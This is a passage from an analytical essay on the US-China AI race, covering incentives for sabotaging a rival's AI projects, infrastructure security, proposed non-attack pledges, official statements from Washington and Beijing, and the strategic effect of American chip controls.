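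Other RAND researchers want more protection for AI infrastructure. Mazarr proposes dispersing, hiding and defending it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making that infrastructure more resilient.

In the closing-window example, both views can be right at different times. Once security has cut the chance of successful sabotage to 20 per cent, even the state that would lose 100 is better off leaving the project alone. But while the chance is still 70 per cent, news that better security is coming gives that state a reason to attack at once. Security is therefore safest if developers put it in place before anyone fears their project.

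Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. If each believed the other, both would have less to fear. But a state that keeps such a promise has fewer ways to prevent an intolerable outcome, and the most obvious one left is to stay ahead. He combines the promise with continued investment to avoid falling decisively behind. A limit on sabotage could therefore speed up the race, but no government has yet made the promise, so this is untested.

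### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither the United States nor China has publicly named a level of AI capability that it would use force to stop the other from reaching. American leaders talk mostly about winning. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). President Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States will stay ahead of China. These statements suggest that Washington would find it very hard to accept a Chinese lead, but they don't show what it would do to prevent one.

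In public, China mainly objects to being held back, and Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and consider putting AI to use as important as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If these assessments are right, China's leaders are not yet afraid enough to find early sabotage attractive. That could change quickly if they came to expect a sudden American breakthrough.

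The two governments have agreed on one limit, but it concerns their own conduct. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, because automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground.

Neither government welcomed the laboratory leaders' calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Trump played them down. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had warned in his essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and he wanted Washington to keep its chip controls and crack down on Chinese use of data centres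 abroad (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). China's commerce ministry also criticised the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). It is hard to tell from these reactions whether Beijing rejects any slowdown or only one that would keep it behind.

The American chip controls withhold something the United States could sell but damage nothing China has built, so they are not sabotage. They may make American sabotage less likely, because a government that expects to keep its lead can wait, and Chinese sabotage more likely, because a state that expects to fall further behind has less to gain by waiting. China still has peaceful ways to respond, such as designing models that need less computing power.
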